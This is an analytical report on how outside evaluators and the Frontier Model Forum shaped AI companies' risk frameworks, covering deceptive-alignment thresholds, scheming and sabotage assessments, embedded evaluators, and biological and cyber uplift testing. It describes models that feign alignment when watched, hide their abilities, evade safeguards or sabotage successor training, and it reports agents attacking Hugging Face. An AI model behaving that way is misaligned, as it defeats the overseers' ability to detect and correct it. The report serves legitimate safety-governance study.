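Google DeepMind revised its framework two months later, in February 2025. It already had thresholds for misuse, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, and now widened the range of hazards it tracked by adding a separate set for "deceptive alignment". METR describes this as a model appearing to share its developers' aims while they are watching but secretly pursuing its own. The new levels concern whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. The company proposed automated monitoring of the model's reasoning for the lower level, but was still researching safeguards for the higher one.

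OpenAI's response in April 2025 was weaker. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) describes new research categories that include models concealing their abilities and evading safeguards. OpenAI was therefore paying attention to scheming but not tracking it as a hazard.

Anthropic first addressed misalignment through its threshold for automated AI research. From October 2024, if a model crossed that threshold, the company had to argue that it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. In the summer of 2025 it piloted such an argument for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, concluding that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR received drafts both with and without redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It considered the exercise a real advance, but warned that METR's review methods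 would not stand up to a developer who tried to game them. It also thought third parties should make their own assessments, possibly with different threat models, as well as checking companies' claims.

### Former insiders and shared ideas

The evidence for outside influence is strongest for autonomy. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, and three developers used the team's definition or a similar one. ARC Evals had also turned a speculative danger into a list of tasks that an agent could pass or fail. This may have mattered as much as the warning itself, because a company can hardly commit to testing for a hazard before somebody has worked out what a test would look like.

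But the people who did this work had close ties to the industry. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had been an alignment researcher at OpenAI until 2022. Christiano had led alignment work there before he founded the center that housed her team. So part of what looks like an outside proposal is a concern that researchers already had at OpenAI and took with them when they left. ARC Evals also depended on OpenAI and Anthropic for the early models it tested.

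Google DeepMind's own staff had also been working on these questions. In March 2024, nine months before Apollo's results, Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company published tests of whether models could spread on their own and reason about themselves. Evan Hubinger, who later joined Anthropic, had described deceptive alignment with colleagues in 2019. Google DeepMind could have written its new thresholds without Apollo, and two months would have been a short time to develop them from nothing.

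Apollo is more likely to have influenced OpenAI, which had Apollo test o1 for scheming and reported the results in that model's safety document. OpenAI therefore knew the findings while it was revising its framework, and its new categories for concealing abilities and evading safeguards match behaviors that Apollo had tested for. Apollo's tests could plausibly have led to these categories, though OpenAI's own researchers were studying the same behaviors.

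The companies had listed automated AI research as a hazard before METR had a benchmark for it. METR has refined how companies track the hazard by influencing how people measure it and, since 2026, how they argue about whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's advice also helped get replication onto the lists, but each company could remove it when its own view of the danger changed, which suggests a limit to what an evaluator can do.

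### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, evaluators gained a new way to influence developers. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and promised to place independent evaluators inside his company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman offered evaluators "employee-like access" after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Later that month, both companies signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

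Apollo argues for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers had usually seen a model only shortly before release. By then, a misaligned model might already have done damage inside the company, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Testers who see only the model also cannot judge the procedures around it, for example whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. And a model may behave differently if it notices somebody is testing it.

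Anthropic announced its main arrangement on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It has three tiers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, where it also has employee-like access.

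OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. The table compares the arrangements as the companies, the evaluators and news reports describe them.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company computers, office space and tools like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or certain details of model design; redactions in set categories, but no veto on publication |
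| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring | Versions of the model from during the run, with training and monitoring records | First phase covers a single run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Substantive talks only with staff whom OpenAI has approved, unless the assessors involve the company first |
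| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for good results, and a "run" is one such round of training.

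No evaluator's remit in the table includes proposing new hazards for a framework. OpenAI's four assessors study alignment and systems for monitoring models. ITPro reports that OpenAI hopes they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines, and might well discover a kind of misbehavior that nobody has described. But METR is looking for failures in one set of models and would be unlikely to find a different sort of hazard, such as a new way to misuse a model against a power grid.

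METR's remit at Anthropic is broad enough that its team could say publicly if it thought Anthropic had overlooked a hazard. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing that view, but it has not promised to add a hazard on METR's advice.

Apollo has influenced the questions in its own assessment. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove the safety claims a developer makes. The next day Apollo published four claims about scheming that it thought every developer should be able to make: that training had not encouraged subversion, that strong tests had not brought it out, that models had never attempted it inside the company, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. When OpenAI announced Apollo's assessment six weeks later, it listed almost exactly the same four claims, as thezvi's quotations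 show. The two may have been negotiating when Apollo published its version, but the similarity is still good evidence that Apollo helped to write the test.

An evaluator who checks a developer's claims can show that one of them is false, but this method gives no particular help with dangers the developer has made no claims about.

In October, METR proposed a comprehensive assessment of the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes in a footnote that its own version will be "less expansive". The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but others had similar complaints. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale,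 told public radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who in her view help outsiders find their blind spots.

OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak with more employees, and Transluce can take disputes over access to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also send the committee its complete, unredacted findings, so a warning could reach people with authority over the company even if the public never saw it.

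Independence is a problem at both companies. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. In thezvi's view, Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

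METR's two November publications on automated research at Anthropic are the most substantial results so far. At OpenAI, the assessors had barely begun by the end of November, and employees had reason to be careful about talking to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties.

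## What have biosecurity experts changed in the biological threat models?

Governments and scientists had studied biological weapons for decades before language models existed, so AI developers could hire people who already knew where attempts to make such weapons tend to fail. METR and Apollo Research, by contrast, had to invent tests for dangers that nobody had yet seen.

Biosecurity experts probe models for dangerous answers, write test questions, run trials that measure uplift, and advise on thresholds. The first three kinds of work are much better documented than the advice. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes the company's work with outside experts, government bodies and national laboratories, and the Frontier Model Forum issues biosafety briefs and holds nuclear workshops, but it is seldom clear who suggested what.

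### The first red team

In early 2023, months before publishing a safety framework, Anthropic asked Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy, to red-team its models. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes six months of work in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours with a model that lacked the monitoring and filters of the public version.

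The experts and the company first agreed on a threat model that specified what information is dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how accurate and reliable an AI model must be before its help matters. One alarming answer is weak evidence of danger, because an attacker would need many correct answers in a row.

Gryphon's executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, explained his team's method to a US Senate forum that December, in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023). His staff wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path to a weapon and asked each one at least ten times, because a model's answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. The team then repeated more than a dozen questions 10,000 times on versions simulating models from several months or a year earlier, which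 did significantly worse. Casagrande thought his team would probably have called the risk low a year earlier, and that models capable of real help might already be available a year later.

Anthropic similarly judged that the effects were small but growing fast, and thought the risk could become real within two or three years. It also found that changes in training reduced harmful answers, and it added filters to its public model.

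The experts influenced how Anthropic assessed biological weapons, but they were not the reason it took up the subject. Anthropic had approached Gryphon, and Amodei had already raised such threats in Senate testimony.

### Measuring uplift on paper

Casagrande acknowledged that red teaming cannot show whether a model is more useful to an attacker than a search engine or a library. Gryphon therefore helped the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compare teams that planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. According to Casagrande, early results suggested that the models improved the operational parts of the plans but made no significant difference to the science. RAND's researchers later concluded that models did not yet increase access to information.

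OpenAI then commissioned a larger experiment with Gryphon, reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Half of the 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use only the internet. The others could also use GPT-4, and the biologists among them had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

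Gryphon wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of making a weapon. Each task concerned a different agent, so that no participant would learn a complete process. Graders scored the answers out of ten for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and average completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although the difference in total accuracy would have been if it were the only one tested. The model did not save time or lead to more inventive answers. The students may have gained less partly because they had the standard version of GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

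OpenAI was unsure how to interpret the results. Standard significance tests guard against false alarms, but when weapons are involved, missing a real effect may be much worse than raising a false alarm. No one knew how large a gain would be dangerous, either. OpenAI used a score of eight out of ten as a provisional threshold for concern and said the field needed more research on where to set thresholds.

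GPT-4 is long out of date, but OpenAI's 2025 framework keeps the study's five stages and its comparison with existing tools. Casagrande co-wrote the study with OpenAI researchers. Gryphon's staff turned the stages, which they may not have invented, into tasks that OpenAI could score.

### A test written by virologists

A trial with 100 vetted people is too expensive to repeat for every new model, so developers also need questions that a computer can grade. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, supplied the best-known set in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, a research organization.

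The Virology Capabilities Test consists of 322 questions, many with images, about what to do when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. Dozens of virologists contributed, and specialists both wrote and reviewed the questions, as Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes in explaining its use of the test. They aimed to test practical knowledge that researchers usually pick up at the bench and that textbooks often leave out.

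Jasper Götting and colleagues, who created the test, also gave it to expert virologists. The experts received questions from their own specialties and could use the internet, but their average score was 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered.

Newer models have moved further ahead. In July 2026, in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave these results:

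| | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% |

Anthropic treats the virologists' average score as the threshold at which a model's ability becomes "notable", so experts have supplied the threshold as well as the questions. But all four models score more than twice as high as the experts, which means the threshold no longer helps distinguish more worrying models from less worrying ones.

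Other companies use the test too. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found it among the three most common benchmarks in developers' biological testing. Automatically graded questions like the test's made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One group of virologists has thus made several companies' measurements more alike without any company having to change its framework's text.

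A high score on a biology test does not necessarily mean that a model is dangerous. According to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio has been trying to move from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it expands what people can do. With Signature Science and Deloitte, which bought Gryphon in 2024, SecureBio has built longer tasks in which a model must plan a whole process. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.80 and 0.87 on the two that Anthropic ran, meeting the company's threshold for notable capability on both. Reflection AI describes a newer set of questions, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

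### Into the laboratory

The most direct way to test whether a model can make up for a lack of training is to put untrained people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

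The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group was taught how to do the work, so participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy.

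The main question was how many participants would complete the core sequence of three tasks. Four participants with language models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), which is no meaningful difference. The clearest sign that models helped was in growing human cells, where 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants with models also reached that goal about six days sooner.

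So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore added an analysis that pooled results from all five tasks. It suggested that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than double the success rate). Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

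The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about late-2026 models, which are far more capable. The researchers warned against treating their result as a worst case.

### Is the obstacle knowledge or skill?

Specialists disagree about what stops people from making biological weapons. A model that explains the science well could remove the main obstacle if that obstacle is knowledge, but it should make much less difference if the obstacle is laboratory skill, which people learn by practice and from mentors.

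After its study with Gryphon, OpenAI inferred that laboratory access and practical expertise were more likely than information to be the bottleneck for bioterrorism. Participants had found detailed information about dangerous agents on the internet more easily than the company expected, yet bioterrorism has been rare.

But the line between knowledge and skill may not be firm. One of Gryphon's red-teamers, who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, judged that models could already help solve common problems with the virus at a postdoctoral level. Casagrande also pointed out that even experienced scientists have no formal training in some parts of making a weapon, and that a model could fill those gaps. The Virology Capabilities Test reflects a similar view, that a model able to explain why an experiment failed can provide, as information,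 part of what people call skill.

Hong and colleagues' results do not fit either account neatly. Specialists had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often gave wrong information about it, including incorrect sequences and materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that videos can teach some of what a mentor would.

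Much therefore depends on which of these failures better models will fix. Wrong DNA sequences should become less common, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer of these errors. A model limited to words may improve more slowly at teaching manual technique. Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, work that could stop a real attacker however good the model is.

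Experts who examine the models directly have also been divided. Anthropic reported in *Strategic warning for AI risk* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some uplift in planning tasks, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Some outside experts saw improvement in the model's knowledge of weapons, but the experts' overall conclusions were mixed.

The companies have dealt with this uncertainty by assuming the worse case. An OpenAI executive said in June 2025 that he expected some successors to o3 to reach the High level for biology (Fortune, 2025). That September, Anthropic wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it could not rule out that its models helped people with a basic scientific education. It kept its precautionary safeguards after Hong and colleagues published their results, and in July 2026 it still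 treated its models as if they had passed the threshold. This seems reasonable, since a weak effect in older models is little evidence about new ones, but it also means that a reassuring trial is unlikely to lead a company to loosen its safeguards.

### Two threat models

The clearest change in the frameworks is that they now separate two dangers that the early documents treated as one. The first is that a model helps a beginner make an existing weapon, and the second is that it helps a skilled team create something new. Anthropic calls its thresholds for these dangers CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for chemical and biological.

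| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team |
| What the model must be able to do | Significantly help them to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential, and to use it | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that the team need not recruit a world-leading specialist |
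| Closest level at OpenAI | High | Critical |
| What Anthropic tested in Claude Opus 5 | Virology questions, longer virology tasks, and evasion of the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders | Designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble |
| Anthropic's judgment of Claude Opus 5 | Treats the threshold as reached | Not reached |

Each threshold requires different evidence. A trial with undergraduates is relevant to CB-1 but almost irrelevant to CB-2, because a state laboratory already has people who can grow cells. For CB-2, Anthropic needs to know whether a model can do the work of the best people in a field. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied a design problem that it had given to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic counts a model's ability as notable if its average performance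 is better than that of three-quarters of them, and Claude Opus 5 passed that mark.

Outside researchers deserve some credit for OpenAI's separation of access to known biological threats from the creation of new ones. OpenAI's 2024 study distinguished "increased access" to known threats from "increased novelty", citing two 2023 papers by biosecurity researchers, one by Jonas Sandbrink and the other by Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose. OpenAI's first framework, published a month before the study, mentioned both dangers but placed them together at its High level. The 2025 version reserves High for help to novices and places new agents at Critical. The study cannot have introduced the distinction, since it tested only access to known threats, but the papers it cites predate both frameworks.

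In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for state weapons programs, a precursor to its CB-2 threat model. The company's February 2026 risk report has a chapter on each of the two threat models.

The experts helped to divide an existing category rather than add a new one, because both companies' weapons categories already covered new agents in principle. One could still argue that CB-2 is a new hazard, since it has its own threshold, its own tests and a different kind of attacker.

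Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in the spring of 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy, and the more precise wording is not necessarily stricter. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* shows that the earlier wording described help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams," and notes that Anthropic considers the change a clarification. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that a model can now give such a team significant help and still fall short of the threshold.

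In June, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Under the threshold's old wording, the same finding might well have meant that the model crossed it. It is unclear whether outside experts asked for the new wording.

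### A few people's judgment

As models become too capable for the tests to measure well, assessments depend more on the judgment of individual experts. Claude Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several automated biology tests, yet Anthropic rated it less capable of making new weapons. One reason was an experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target and ignore a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run, after giving up on part of the goal, and none in the other, because it kept checking its own work.

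The September 2026 judgment on Claude Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on human experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique on LessWrong, agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2. But it estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks, although the company gave outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine for other dangers, such as autonomy. For major releases, the critique recommends reviews like the one the non-profit SecureBio did of an earlier risk report, in which SecureBio could publish its own conclusions.

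So few experts are involved that one or two cautious or confident ones could change the result. Outsiders can't easily see the experts' influence because Anthropic decides whom to ask and how much weight to give their answers.

Chemical weapons receive much less attention than biological ones, even though they share the same thresholds. Anthropic ran no dedicated chemical red teaming on Opus 5, and all five automated tests in that model's system card concern biology. Testing by government institutes may cover some of the gap.

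### Can biologists widen the list?

One objection to relying on these experts is that a company chooses to focus on biology before it hires them, so their advice will be about biology. A virologist has no special knowledge of power grids or election campaigns, and a biosecurity contractor has no commercial reason to suggest that a client spend its money on those areas instead.

Gryphon's second project for Anthropic helps test this objection, because the company asked for a wider view. Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to identify the misuse that models should not assist. The experts' scenarios went well beyond mass-casualty weapons and included the collapse of an ecosystem, damage to the part of the economy that depends on biology, and disruption of laboratories that study dangerous pathogens. Casagrande hoped the results would keep people from viewing AI safety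 "with a narrow lens".

The listed scenarios all involve misuse of biology or biological research. Their stated purpose was to help train models not to assist with such misuse, which is ordinary product safety. Neither CB-1 nor CB-2 mentions ecosystems or economic damage. The workshops widened what Anthropic might train a model to refuse but did not add to the hazards it tracks.

Biologists may still have indirectly helped developers track other hazards. Anthropic described its 2023 red teaming as a trial run for a method it could use in many fields, and thought the method might work for risks such as deception. A company that has turned experts' concerns into a threat model and a repeatable test should find it easier to do so again. But specialists in the other field would have to raise the concerns, and someone at the company would have to decide to consult them.

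## What does the Frontier Model Forum do to its members' risk lists?

The Frontier Model Forum consults specialists on behalf of several companies at once, so a concern that reaches the Forum can reach all of them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, still counted these six as members in his June testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026). By then the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and testing. It also runs a private channel through which members warn each other about threats and vulnerabilities.

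The Frontier Model Forum is only partly an outsider. According to its website, members' fees pay for its work and their representatives make up the board that oversees it. Its published conditions for joining have included a promise of at least three years' financial support and evidence that the company's safety reviews can delay or stop a release. At its founding, the Forum said it would set up an advisory board of people with diverse backgrounds, but the governance section of its website mentions only the executive director and the companies' board. Microsoft and Amazon, which name the Forum as an outside party in their frameworks, therefore help to fund and oversee it.

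### Where outside experts come in

By March 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had five workstreams: biology, cybersecurity, nuclear security, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. Its *AI-Bio Workstream* and its cybersecurity workstream both try to develop shared threat models, tests and safeguards, and a common approach to thresholds. They draw heavily on the members' specialists and bring in outside scientists through workshops and discussions. Experts also review the material before the Forum publishes it, because a detailed account of a threat could help an attacker.

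The amount of outside input varies. The Forum discussed its biological thresholds with people from universities, industry and government, but based its main cyber report on discussions among its member firms.

An outside expert usually joins a workstream whose subject the Frontier Model Forum has already chosen. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, for example, seeks out specialists in cryptography and network security. A researcher who studies elections or addiction has no obvious workstream to join. The Forum's *Publications* lists 24 issue briefs, technical reports and research updates up to July 2026. Five are about biology alone, and no title mentions manipulation, discrimination or unemployment.

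### Four features of a suitable risk

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) gives four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework. The table applies them to two imaginary harms that don't come from the Forum. In the first, criminals use a model to shut down several power grids at once. In the second, hospitals rely on AI for diagnosis until, after twenty years, few doctors can diagnose patients without it.

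| Feature | Attack on power grids | Loss of medical skill |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened marginal risk: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools offer | Yes, if the criminals could not have done it otherwise | Probably, if older software left more of the judgment to doctors |
| Severity and scale: severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage | Yes | Possibly, when added up over many hospitals and years |
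| Credibility: there is a believable path to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Velocity and irreversibility: the harm is instantaneous or potentially irreversible | Yes, the grids fail within minutes | Unclear, because the decline is slow but could be hard to undo |

The last feature accounts for most of the exclusions. Read literally, it covers slow harms that nobody can reverse, which might include the loss of medical skill once the doctors who could teach it have retired. But the Forum explains that risks with this feature typically give developers too little warning to respond in time. Medical schools would have years of warning, so a company applying this reasoning would probably leave the loss of medical skill out.

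The Frontier Model Forum argues that conventional risk management may be inadequate for some risks, and that frameworks add scrutiny for those. It particularly values the frameworks' "if-then" commitments for harms that have not yet happened, because such commitments keep a company from paying for safeguards too early or introducing them too late.

A company could write such a commitment for attacks on power grids, but one for a decline in doctors' skills would be hard to write. Any model useful to a hospital could contribute to the decline, but no single release would cause it, and if one company withheld a model, a hospital could use a competitor's. Changing how hospitals train doctors would be a more likely remedy.

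This is a good reason not to give every harm a capability threshold, but it does not show that companies deal adequately with the harms they leave out. The Forum says many developers have broader policies for other risks, but these policies rarely include a threshold that could delay a release. Without setting a threshold, a company could also, for example, commit to measuring a slow harm every year and publishing the results.

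The four features probably came from the members. OpenAI had published its five criteria for tracking a hazard two months earlier, and four of them closely match the Forum's. The fifth, that the capability must be measurable, is missing from the Forum's list. The Forum's example of economic damage is also lower, at tens of billions of dollars rather than the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's framework.

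### Three domains of consensus

In the same report, the Frontier Model Forum identifies CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behavior as three "domains" that companies increasingly agree belong in a framework. The autonomy domain includes models that pursue aims in conflict with human intentions and models that rapidly improve themselves, for example by automating AI research. In April, the Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) had given the same three domains as examples.

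According to the Forum, every member's framework included risks in at least two of the three domains. This is modest agreement, since a company could omit a whole domain and still fit the description. A company could also count as covering CBRN weapons without tracking all four kinds. OpenAI, for instance, tracked only chemical and biological weapons.

The Forum found this consensus by surveying frameworks its members had already published, so its finding cannot be the reason these hazards are on their lists. The finding might still influence a company that writes a framework later. The Forum says that, as evidence and expert opinion develop, other domains may reach the same status, but it describes no procedure for proposing one. It mentions that some developers look for unfamiliar risks by studying how people use their models and consulting experts in fields they do not yet cover.

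The consensus has not stopped members from going further. Google DeepMind tracks harmful manipulation, which is in none of the three domains.

### The nuclear workshops

Nuclear security is the clearest case of the Frontier Model Forum taking up a subject with a new group of outsiders. In June 2025 the Forum's website listed no nuclear workstream. That year the Forum held a series of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organization, and by March 2026 it had added one.

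The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, from January 2026, summarizes the workshops' findings. Because studying nuclear weapons depends on classified information, the participants concentrated on an earlier stage, the security of civilian nuclear materials and facilities, and on how AI might help people who want to do harm there. The Forum left out the risks of using AI inside nuclear facilities, such as in their control systems.

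The nuclear specialists repeatedly named two outcomes as the most severe: theft of material usable in a nuclear device, and sabotage that releases a large amount of radiation. They and the AI experts thought models might help attackers piece together scattered public information about a facility, plan an attack, and deceive the staff. All three would also be useful against other kinds of infrastructure. The Forum concluded that AI was more likely to act as an "accelerant" to existing threats than to create new ones.

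An attacker's main obstacle is getting hold of nuclear material, which guards, barriers and alarms protect. Knowledge is less of an obstacle than it may be in biology. The Forum therefore suggested that testing and strengthening security at nuclear facilities may be better than concentrating on the capabilities of AI models. It was unsure which industry should act, since an AI company could remove certain information from its models or block some requests, and facility operators could publish less about their sites.

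There is little sign that the workshops widened any member's list. Some lists already included nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reproduces the members' wording as of May 2025, when the thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in general. The Forum reports no member going further, for example by adding a separate threshold for help with stealing nuclear material or sabotaging a reactor.

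Members that have visibly changed how they treat nuclear weapons have given them less attention. OpenAI did so in April 2025, nine months before the Forum published its findings. Anthropic's thresholds still referred to CBRN weapons in May 2025, but its current weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, name only chemical and biological weapons. The workshops might have given Anthropic a reason for this change, because they suggested that a model's knowledge matters less in the nuclear field. But the timing does not prove a connection, and the company could have had other reasons.

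The experts could still influence frameworks by refining the cyber category, for example by including a simulated nuclear plant in a test of attacks on infrastructure. The Forum plans to develop shared threat models with governments and civil society, as well as tests that do not require secret information.

### A common threshold for biology

The Frontier Model Forum has had more effect on how companies describe the hazards they already track than on which hazards they track. In its biosafety brief, the Forum found that all six members' frameworks contained variations on one threshold. A model crosses it if it gives people with limited scientific training significantly more help in obtaining, making or using a biological weapon than other available resources do. The Forum helped fund a laboratory trial that tested this kind of help with novices.

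The only danger all members agreed on was helping people with little skill create weapons. Several members also had thresholds for helping experts create new weapons, but the Forum left these out of the common definition. It listed five abilities that testers should consider together, ranging from helping acquire materials to doing biological research independently.

The definition specifies who receives the help and what they are trying to do, but not how much help counts as "significant". Members used words such as "material" and "meaningful", none of which has an agreed measure. The Forum acknowledged that this could make it hard to compare companies.

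They also disagreed about what to compare a model with. In May 2025, OpenAI used the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta used other tools available at the time of the test. If a new model explains a difficult laboratory procedure well, but a free model already explains it just as well, the new model may give a great deal of uplift over the tools of 2021 but none over today's. Two careful companies could therefore get the same results from the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed what the Forum describes as a common threshold.

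A fixed-year baseline keeps a company from changing its standard to suit itself, but it may become less relevant as the world changes. A moving baseline shows how much risk one more model would add, but it allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add a little danger without crossing a threshold and the total could become large. The Forum treats the choice as an open question and thinks the industry would benefit from a common practice.

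### How alike are the cyber thresholds?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) reports that every member now names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It describes an emerging consensus on two thresholds, one for a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and one for a model that carries out a whole attack by itself. The members' own wording, as the Forum recorded it in January 2026, is less uniform. The table condenses that wording and leaves out Microsoft's two lower levels.

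| Member | Who carries out the attack | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person | Help find new, valuable software flaws, and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
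| Meta | The model itself in two thresholds; not specified in the third | Break into a well-protected corporate network; find and exploit critical flaws before defenders can fix them; cause widespread losses through fraud |
| Microsoft | People with low to medium skill; at the top level, also well-resourced experts | Help with highly destructive attacks; at the top level, help exploit major flaws or attack hardened targets in new ways |
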